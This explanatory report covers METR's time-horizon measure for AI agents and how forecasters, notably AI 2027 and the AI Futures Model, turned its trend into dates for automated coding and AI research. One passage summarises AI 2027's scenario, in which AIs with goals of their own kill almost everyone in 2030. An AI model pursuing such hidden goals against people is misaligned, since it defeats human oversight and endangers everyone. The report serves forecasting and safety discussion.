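# METR's time-horizon trend as an input to AI forecasting, including AI 2027

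## What METR's trend measures and how it entered forecasting

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what leading AI models can do. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, a measure for AI agents, which are language models with tools and a software loop that lets them work through many steps without human help. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The best measured 50% horizon has grown roughly exponentially, from about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about a human work week for the strongest models of late 2026.

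Because the growth has been so steady, METR has extrapolated the trend, and other forecasters have used it to estimate when AI will take over programming and then AI research. The most famous of these forecasts is AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The reliability of such dates depends first on what the trend measures, which is narrower and odder than most popular descriptions suggest.

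### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, all scored by a program. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One of the shorter multi-step tasks is a nine-minute search for a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, including the fix, and a longer one is eight hours of work to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark.

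METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For 21 tasks, METR had no human timings and used its researchers' estimates.

These people had the skills for the job but had never seen the particular code before, which makes a large difference to what an "hour" means here. On a handful of fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

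Next come the agents. Kwa and colleagues ran each one about eight times on every task; METR now does six runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task gives a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

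p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit supplies the other two numbers, h and β. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms the same formula gives the odds of success in a simpler form:

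p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. If β = 1, the predicted success rate of an agent with a one-hour horizon declines smoothly from 80% on a 15-minute task to 50% on a one-hour task, 20% on a four-hour task and about 6% on a 16-hour task.

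Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, pointed out in a note on its limitations for METR (2026) that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on tasks it usually fails. This happens because only two numbers describe the whole fitted curve, and the improvement makes the curve flatter. Kwa called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought". Measuring a 99% horizon isn't feasible because it would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

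The last step is the trend. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by least squares. A straight line on that scale is exponential growth:

h(d) = h₀ · 2^((d − d₀) / D)

where d is the date, h₀ the horizon at a starting date d₀, and D the doubling time. For models up to March 2025, METR found that this fitted much better than either a linear or a hyperbolic curve.

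METR trusts the trend's slope more than the individual points, with good reason. If the task suite contains unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out too low, and the trend line shifts down without its slope changing much. In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) likewise found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, while the horizons changed far more. The individual estimates are imprecise. METR's first figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa, in a note for METR, admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The scale may also be uneven, since Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for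 AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### What a horizon is not

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a human, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go and look fewer things up. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes the next problem.

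A 50% success rate at a given task length falls somewhere between always solving half of the tasks and having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon does not measure the share of jobs an AI can do. An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a programmer's day of work, because the programmer knows the codebase and the colleagues, and much of the work cannot be scored automatically. Horizons can also be very different outside software. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet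 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

### The March 2025 result and the one-month task

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the work, reported a doubling time of about seven months over six years. The current version of the paper puts it at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The most capable model it covers, OpenAI's o3, has a horizon of about 110 minutes and is clearly above the trend line, one of the signs that growth may have sped up from 2024. The 80% horizons double at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Part of the gain came from agents learning to recover from mistakes. Repeating an action that did not work caused 12 of 31 sampled failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 2 of 32 by the later o1.

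METR chose a month of human work, 167 hours, as the target for its own forecast, partly because researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month would surpass people at tasks like writing large applications and founding startups. It also chose a month because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as they do.

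In March 2025, the best model in METR's announcement, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that takes 52 months and leads to July 2029, while doubling every 3.5 months takes 26 months and leads to May 2027.

Kwa and colleagues got a similar result from the full data. Their central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's discussion section ends that interval in mid-2030, but its introduction ends it in mid-2031. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continues, they put the likely date around 2027, though with low confidence because only seven leading models fell in that period. o3 is above the trend line, and starting from that single model instead would move the date to early 2029, even at seven months per doubling.

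Because the trend line is steep, even a large error in the measured horizons shifts the forecast relatively little. If every horizon were ten times too long, the one-month task would arrive 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, later. METR accordingly said that a tenfold error changes the date by only about two years. An error in the doubling time matters much more. Halving it brings the date forward by 26 months in the example above, and the gap widens with every further doubling. METR's interval covers only noise in the tasks, runs, models and method. It leaves out the chance that the trend will change or does not hold for real work, and Kwa and colleagues say that these two possibilities account for most of their uncertainty.

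### Newer task suites, shorter doubling times

METR soon began to run out of tasks that were hard enough for the models. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-measured 14 models and kept the old figures for the earliest ones. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

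That drop came largely from re-measuring existing models. The horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Kwa's note reports a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

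By spring the new suite was also nearly too easy to measure the best models. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In early March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. Forecasters can infer from such a measurement that a model is very capable, but they can infer little about how capable it is.

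METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses tasks far longer than the old ones and some that call for judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that, on these harder tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a human about a work week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

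| Task suite | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Original, extended through 2025 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original, extended through 2025 | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Original, extended through 2025 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
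| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Harder tasks, November 2026 | recent leading models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2024 and almost identical to the original suite's 109. It is evidence that the fast trend has continued, but not that it has sped up. In the worked example, seven-month doublings would have brought the best horizon to about seven hours twenty months after March 2025, and 3.5-month doublings would have brought it to about 52. The November 2026 horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, is close to the second figure. A one-month task, at 167 hours, is about two doublings further, which would take a little over seven months at the current rate and put it in mid-2027.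 However, this comparison uses results from different sets of tasks, and the January revision showed that changing the tasks can change the numbers even when the models stay the same.

### How the graph spread

The chart drew attention well beyond the people who build and test AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the most important chart in the world". A podcast interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was titled *The most important graph in AI right now*. In April 2026 The New York Times ran a long article on the chart, which The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The article suggested, half-jokingly, that the chart was holding up the world's stock markets.

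The Times article gets the main limits right. It says that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, that the chart does not count the jobs AI could replace, and that critics dispute the method. But it introduces the measure as a way to learn how long agents can work before they get stuck, which again confuses the time horizon with running time. It also says that agents complete the tasks "reliably", when they complete them about half the time. METR is partly responsible for this second error, since its own captions used the phrase "50% reliability" for an even chance of success.

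Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) made a larger error, telling its audience that AI was getting twice as good every seven months. METR's trend is a doubling in the length of task that AI has a 50% chance of completing. On a curve with β = 1, doubling the horizon raises the chance of success on a task at the old horizon from 50% to 67%, which is a real improvement but well short of "twice as good". Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that people can hand over because, as Kwa points out in a note for METR, an agent that needs help half as often will probably need more help each time. On social media, the most common mistake was to omit the word "software". Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that posts about the 2025 paper had stretched its result to tasks in general, a claim that does not appear in the paper.

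MIT Technology Review published an article about misreadings of the chart, calling it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, one of the paper's authors, told the reporter Grace Huckins that "people are reading too much into the graph", and the journalist Derek Thompson later used that remark as the starting point for a list of myths about it. The magazine covered the chart again when the harder tasks came out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises that second article and rightly focuses on how far progress on work that a program can check carries over to work that it cannot. However, the summary wrongly says that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and readers who confuse the two will miss the acceleration on which the shorter forecasts depend.

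Forecasters had taken up the trend a year before the Times did. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called it "probably the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do everything at least as well as human professionals. Kokotajlo expected superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, perhaps 10% less, and said that a quick calculation with a colleague, Eli Lifland, pointed to AGI in 2028. Kwa largely agreed about the direction but explained in the same thread that the paper had made no such forecast because nobody could say whether the speed-up was 10% or 20% per doubling, so the result would have depended heavily on prior belief. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors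 published AI 2027 the following month, and their timelines model needed a value for that speed-up.

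## How AI 2027 turned the trend into a date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a detailed story about the next few years of AI. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain fully automates its coding in March 2027. Its AIs then take over AI research and build increasingly capable successors. Within about a year, these are superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, which gives it just enough time to make its AIs safe.

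The argument for the year is in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Nikola Jurkovic was then a part-time intern at METR. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates. The supplement forecasts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must do the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The agents do not have to be good at deciding which experiments to run.

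### The year came before the graph

AI Futures Project's blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon* jokes that the models' agreement on 2027 was "nice and convenient and we named the scenario" after it. The joke makes it easy to assume that the team extended METR's curve, got 2027 and wrote a story to match.

The 2027 date in AI 2027 predates METR's graph. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, Lifland said that the first draft dates from early 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2027. METR published its graph a year later, about two weeks before the scenario came out. Kokotajlo had originally reasoned that AIs were already very good at most things other than long, multi-step work, and that companies had barely begun to train them for it. By the time Lifland built the timelines forecast, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the forecast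 mostly explained the authors' thinking and changed the plot very little.

The graph did influence Lifland, whose median for AGI moved from the mid-2030s to around 2031 in the year before publication, partly because of this modelling. But the forecast is better read as a check on whether 2027 was plausible than as the source of the date. The check was also easy to pass, since the forecasters set many of the inputs by judgment.

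### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The simpler of the supplement's two models, time horizon extension, continues METR's trend directly. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic add to METR's definition the condition that the AI must finish a task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human would.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two years. One of Jurkovic's reasons was that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's measure, so an AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached months. Lifland thought six months would be enough on the real work of an AI company, but raised the figure to 10 years on METR's tasks, because those tasks give clearer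 feedback than real projects and METR timed people who were new to the code. Lifland's interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

Both used a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to nine months. This was a compromise between METR's estimates of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for 2024 onward, and the 2.5 months found on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in open-source software.

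Lifland and Jurkovic then estimated how likely the doubling time was to stay the same (exponential growth), shrink by 10% with each doubling (superexponential) or grow by 10% (subexponential). Lifland gave these probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%.

At 2,000 working hours a year, a horizon of 1.5 months is 250 hours, which is 1,000 times the starting horizon and takes about 10 doublings. A horizon of ten years is 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times the starting horizon and takes 16.3 doublings.

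| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Constant 4.5 months each | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months | 71 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 168 months |

These waits, counted from April 2025, end between September 2027 and April 2039. Lifland's much stricter requirement adds 28 months if growth is exponential but only eight if it is superexponential, because the last few doublings are so short. The exact horizon a superhuman coder requires therefore matters little to someone who is confident in superexponential growth.

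### A curve that reaches infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is then a geometric series:

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total can never exceed T / (1 − r). With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, that limit is 45 months. An unlimited number of doublings fits into those 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. Written as a function of t, the number of months since the start, the horizon is:

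h(t) = 15 minutes · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

After 40 months this gives about 240 working years, and after 44 months about nine million.

The date of the limit is very sensitive to r. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months. If each took 15% less, it would become infinite after 30 months. The April model nevertheless used 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland told AXRP that the choice was crude and that 0.9, meaning each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, had seemed "roughly reasonable".

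AI 2027 had better arguments for the general direction than for the number. One is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these well enough for a one-year project might need few new skills for a much longer one. The AI Futures Project argues that going from one second to one day should take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although the two ratios are similar. The other argument is that METR's doubling time has been shorter since 2024.

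### Speed, cost and AI research

The remaining adjustments convert the date when an AI has a long enough horizon into the date when a company has a superhuman coder internally. The forecast adds a central estimate of four months for the AI to reach the required speed and cost, with an interval from two weeks to 30 months. It then subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than the ones they release.

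The largest adjustment is for AI that speeds up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's version, research on algorithms starts out about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI and becomes 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Overall progress at that point is (8.5 + 1) / 2, or 4.75, times the 2024 rate. Jurkovic's final multiplier was 5.5.

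With Lifland's central values, the published formula roughly halves the total wait. That is how Lifland's median from this model could be August 2027, 28 months away, when the worked example gives 37 months even on the faster curve. Because of this adjustment, even the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second model, called "benchmarks and gaps." It starts from the point when AI saturates RE-Bench, the machine learning part of METR's suite, by scoring about as well as the best human would in eight hours. The forecasters then estimate how long AI will need to close each gap between that benchmark and the real job.

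METR's trend is the basis for the first of these gaps, from an 80% horizon of a few hours to one of weeks or a month. Lifland's median estimate for crossing it was 18 months at the 2024 rate of progress. His medians for six more gaps, including large codebases, work without automatic feedback, and cost and speed, add up to 24.5 months. FutureSearch estimated 12.7 months for the horizon gap, out of a total of about 75. The trend therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of Lifland's total but only a sixth of FutureSearch's, and most of the rest comes from judgment about systems that did not yet exist.

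| Forecast for a superhuman coder (median, with 80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension, April 2025 | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Time horizon extension, May 2025 | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | October 2027 (2025 to 2044) | January 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
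| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | none | none |
| Overall forecast, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall forecasts also allow for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single most likely year. Their medians are all later than 2027 because the distributions have long right tails. Many readers took 2027 for the central forecast, so Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about this to the scenario's front page in November 2025.

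Lifland made the May revisions after comments from a reader, Peter Johnson. The most important revision accounted for diminishing returns, which added 13 months to the time-horizon model's forecast and eight to the other model's. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so part of any increase in research speed only offsets the greater difficulty of later ones. The April version had assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, algorithms improve twice as fast. The May version also changed superexponential growth so that it begins immediately in only a quarter of the runs, with further chances to begin as the horizon gets longer.

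### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of both models and their code. The AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and in detail that December, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes.

titotal's most striking observation was that the starting horizon has no effect on when the superexponential curve becomes infinite. It does not appear in T / (1 − r), so an AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that began with 15 minutes. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since they take the ease of doubling to depend on how capable the AI already is. In their view, the whole curve should move to the right. With the April parameters,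 an AI with a one-millisecond horizon would then need about 26 years just to reach 15 minutes.

This answers the nanosecond example well but leaves the more important problem unsolved. The date of the infinite horizon still depends entirely on two numbers. The forecasters estimated one from conflicting trends and more or less guessed the other.

titotal also thought that the case for superexponential growth was too weak to carry so much probability. One of the original arguments was that the delay between training a model and releasing it had shrunk. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the authors withdrew the argument. On the main point, they conceded that their thinking had been underdeveloped but concluded that 45% had been too low. If an AI is better than humans at tasks of every length, they argued, its horizon is infinite, and a horizon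 can only become infinite at a finite level of AI progress if growth is eventually faster than exponential. METR's paper makes the same argument.

That argument supports faster growth at some point, but not a steady 10% reduction starting at 15 minutes. Lifland tested the 10% figure by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without first working out what the estimates implied for r. Comparing a jump from one to four hours with a jump from one to four weeks gave an r of about 0.93. Comparing the jump from one to four weeks with a jump from one to four years gave about 0.7. By Lifland's intuitions, the curve speeds up too much at short horizons and too little at long ones.

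The most damaging part of titotal's critique came from running the models backwards. They fitted METR's past measurements poorly and implied that, a few years earlier, AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The AI Futures Project traced much of this to an error in its code. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the research multiplier was supposed to be 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The code instead calculated √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, which greatly exaggerated the help from AI along the way. Correcting the error moved the time-horizon model's median nine months later. The superexponential curve then fitted the past measurements much better, which the AI Futures Project attributes largely to luck, since it had not checked the fit before publishing.

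Together, the corrections, including those from May, moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors call such revisions normal in a young field, and 30% is still high for an event this consequential. But the corrections nearly doubled the median wait, from 28 months to 55, without any new evidence about AI.

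The graph that the authors used to publicise the forecast also contained an error. It was meant to show a simplified curve, separate from either model, on which each doubling of the horizon was 15% easier than the last. The authors instead applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm, so the published curve rose too fast in 2025. When they compared new METR results with it, they were using a harder standard than their model implied.

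Beyond the errors, titotal objected to using such a model to guide action at all, because many different curves fit the same few points. The authors agreed that many curves fit, but replied that people have to bet on some timeline, for example when they decide whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Lifland later told AXRP that dependence on people's intuitions was "an unavoidable problem currently" in this kind of forecasting. The authors' argument is a fair defence of publishing the model, but because the model depends on intuition, a reader with different intuitions has little reason to adopt its dates.

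### How the scenario has kept pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on their scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, with a best result of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. AI's speed-up of research was also behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's passage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

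The time horizon itself did better than the average. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April model that matched the scenario's dates, though at only 0.66 times the pace of the misdrawn graph. This is good evidence for a doubling time of around 4.5 months, but almost no evidence for or against superexponential growth. Before any speed-up from AI research, a 15-minute horizon would reach 60 minutes after nine months with a constant doubling time and 65 minutes with a shrinking one, a difference far too small for METR to detect. By April 2027, the horizons would be about 10 hours and 38 hours, respectively.

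By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a narrower comparison using a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, AI's acceleration of AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario.

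## From a coding trend to forecasts of automated AI research

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its two AI 2027 models with the AI Futures Model. METR's trend still largely determined the new model's date for full coding automation, but it had no direct role in forecasting the next step, the automation of AI research. Over the following year, the forecasters came to rely on the trend less for coding too.

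### Inside the AI Futures Model

The model is based on effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its training compute and halves the compute its algorithms need for a given result has four times the effective compute. The forecasters use METR's measurements to estimate a curve for how the horizon rises with effective compute. They then guess what horizon full coding automation would need and use the curve to find the corresponding effective compute. How soon a company reaches that level depends on its chips, its staff and how much AI already helps with research, so changes in these can move the forecast date without any change to the curve.

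The coding milestone, the Automated Coder, is also new. It is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. In the model, it has to keep the company's work moving as fast as human coders without AI would, using 5% of the company's compute. This is a much lower bar than the one for AI 2027's superhuman coder, which had to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

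After that point the horizon keeps growing but no longer affects the forecast. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can fully automate AI research. Unlimited programming is not enough to reach it, because experiments also need compute. A company can learn more from the same compute if it has better research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. METR has no graph for taste, so the forecasters estimated its rate of improvement from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures.

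### Why coding automation moved back

With every setting at its median, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model put it in December 2031, between three and five years later. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year gap as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
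|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

Only about seven months of this came from the 80% horizon growing more slowly than the old settings implied. Most of the rest came from better modelling, especially lower estimates of how much AI helps with research early on.

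The five years are measured against the model as first published, before the AI Futures Project corrected it for diminishing returns and the coding error. Lifland's corrected median was already November 2029, so the new model moved it only two or three years later. Lifland's overall judgment moved even less, from 2030 for a superhuman coder to mid-2032 for an Automated Coder. That judgment had always been later than the old model's output because Lifland expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was 2030.

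### How much easier each doubling gets

In the new model, as in AI 2027's, each doubling of the horizon can take less or more progress than the one before. The doubling difficulty growth factor is the ratio of each step in effective compute to the previous one. Suppose the 80% horizon is half an hour and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years, which is 13.6 doublings away. The total distance is then 13.6 times the first step if the factor is 1, 7.6 times if it is 0.9, and about 26 times if it is 1.1.

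In the January 2026 METR note on limitations, Kwa warned that this one parameter, for which there is little data, can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. In a milder test by Kokotajlo, switching from superexponential to exponential growth, with everything else fixed, delayed the forecast by five years, to 2034. With exponential growth at the faster recent pace of about four months per doubling, the forecast was 2030.

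Kokotajlo leaned against treating the recent pace as proof of superexponential growth. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. In 2024 companies had also begun to use far more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They could not keep increasing that amount so quickly once it made up most of their training compute, so the trend might well slow down again.

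The required horizon is just as hard to determine. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. Kwa asks in the note whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. Kwa sees no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a human. A horizon also doesn't convert directly into a speed-up of research. Estimating the speed-up would require measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

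### If compute slows down

A much slower forecast comes from tying the horizon to compute alone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, begin with two assumptions. The first is that the horizon depends only on effective compute. The second is that algorithms improve through experiments, and that compute is the only thing limiting how many experiments researchers can run:

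dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is compute for experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Algorithmic progress therefore slows when compute growth slows, and cannot make up for the lost compute growth.

Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's total research compute grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. They apply this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the projected date is seven years later than under the simple trend, because more of the remaining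 progress has to happen after the slowdown.

As a test, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so differences in compute should explain the differences in horizon. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened at the top. If that flattening is real, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. But two families are limited evidence, and the authors do not treat the test as decisive.

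The assumption that compute is the only bottleneck rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems that do research improve AI faster and faster without any increase in compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their forecast holds only until such a process begins. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slowed horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this check uses the growth of OpenAI's human staff, about 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour could grow far faster. With the same estimates, about two extra percentage points of growth in research labour would make up for each point of compute growth lost. The seven-year delay therefore assumes that AI adds little to research labour.

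### The 2026 revisions

In early 2026, evidence from the horizon trend pointed towards earlier dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and added newly measured models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Opus 4.6. This lower requirement reflects a judgment about what the horizon means, and at four months per doubling it alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

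| Median for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | none |
| Just before the April update | late 2029 | early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

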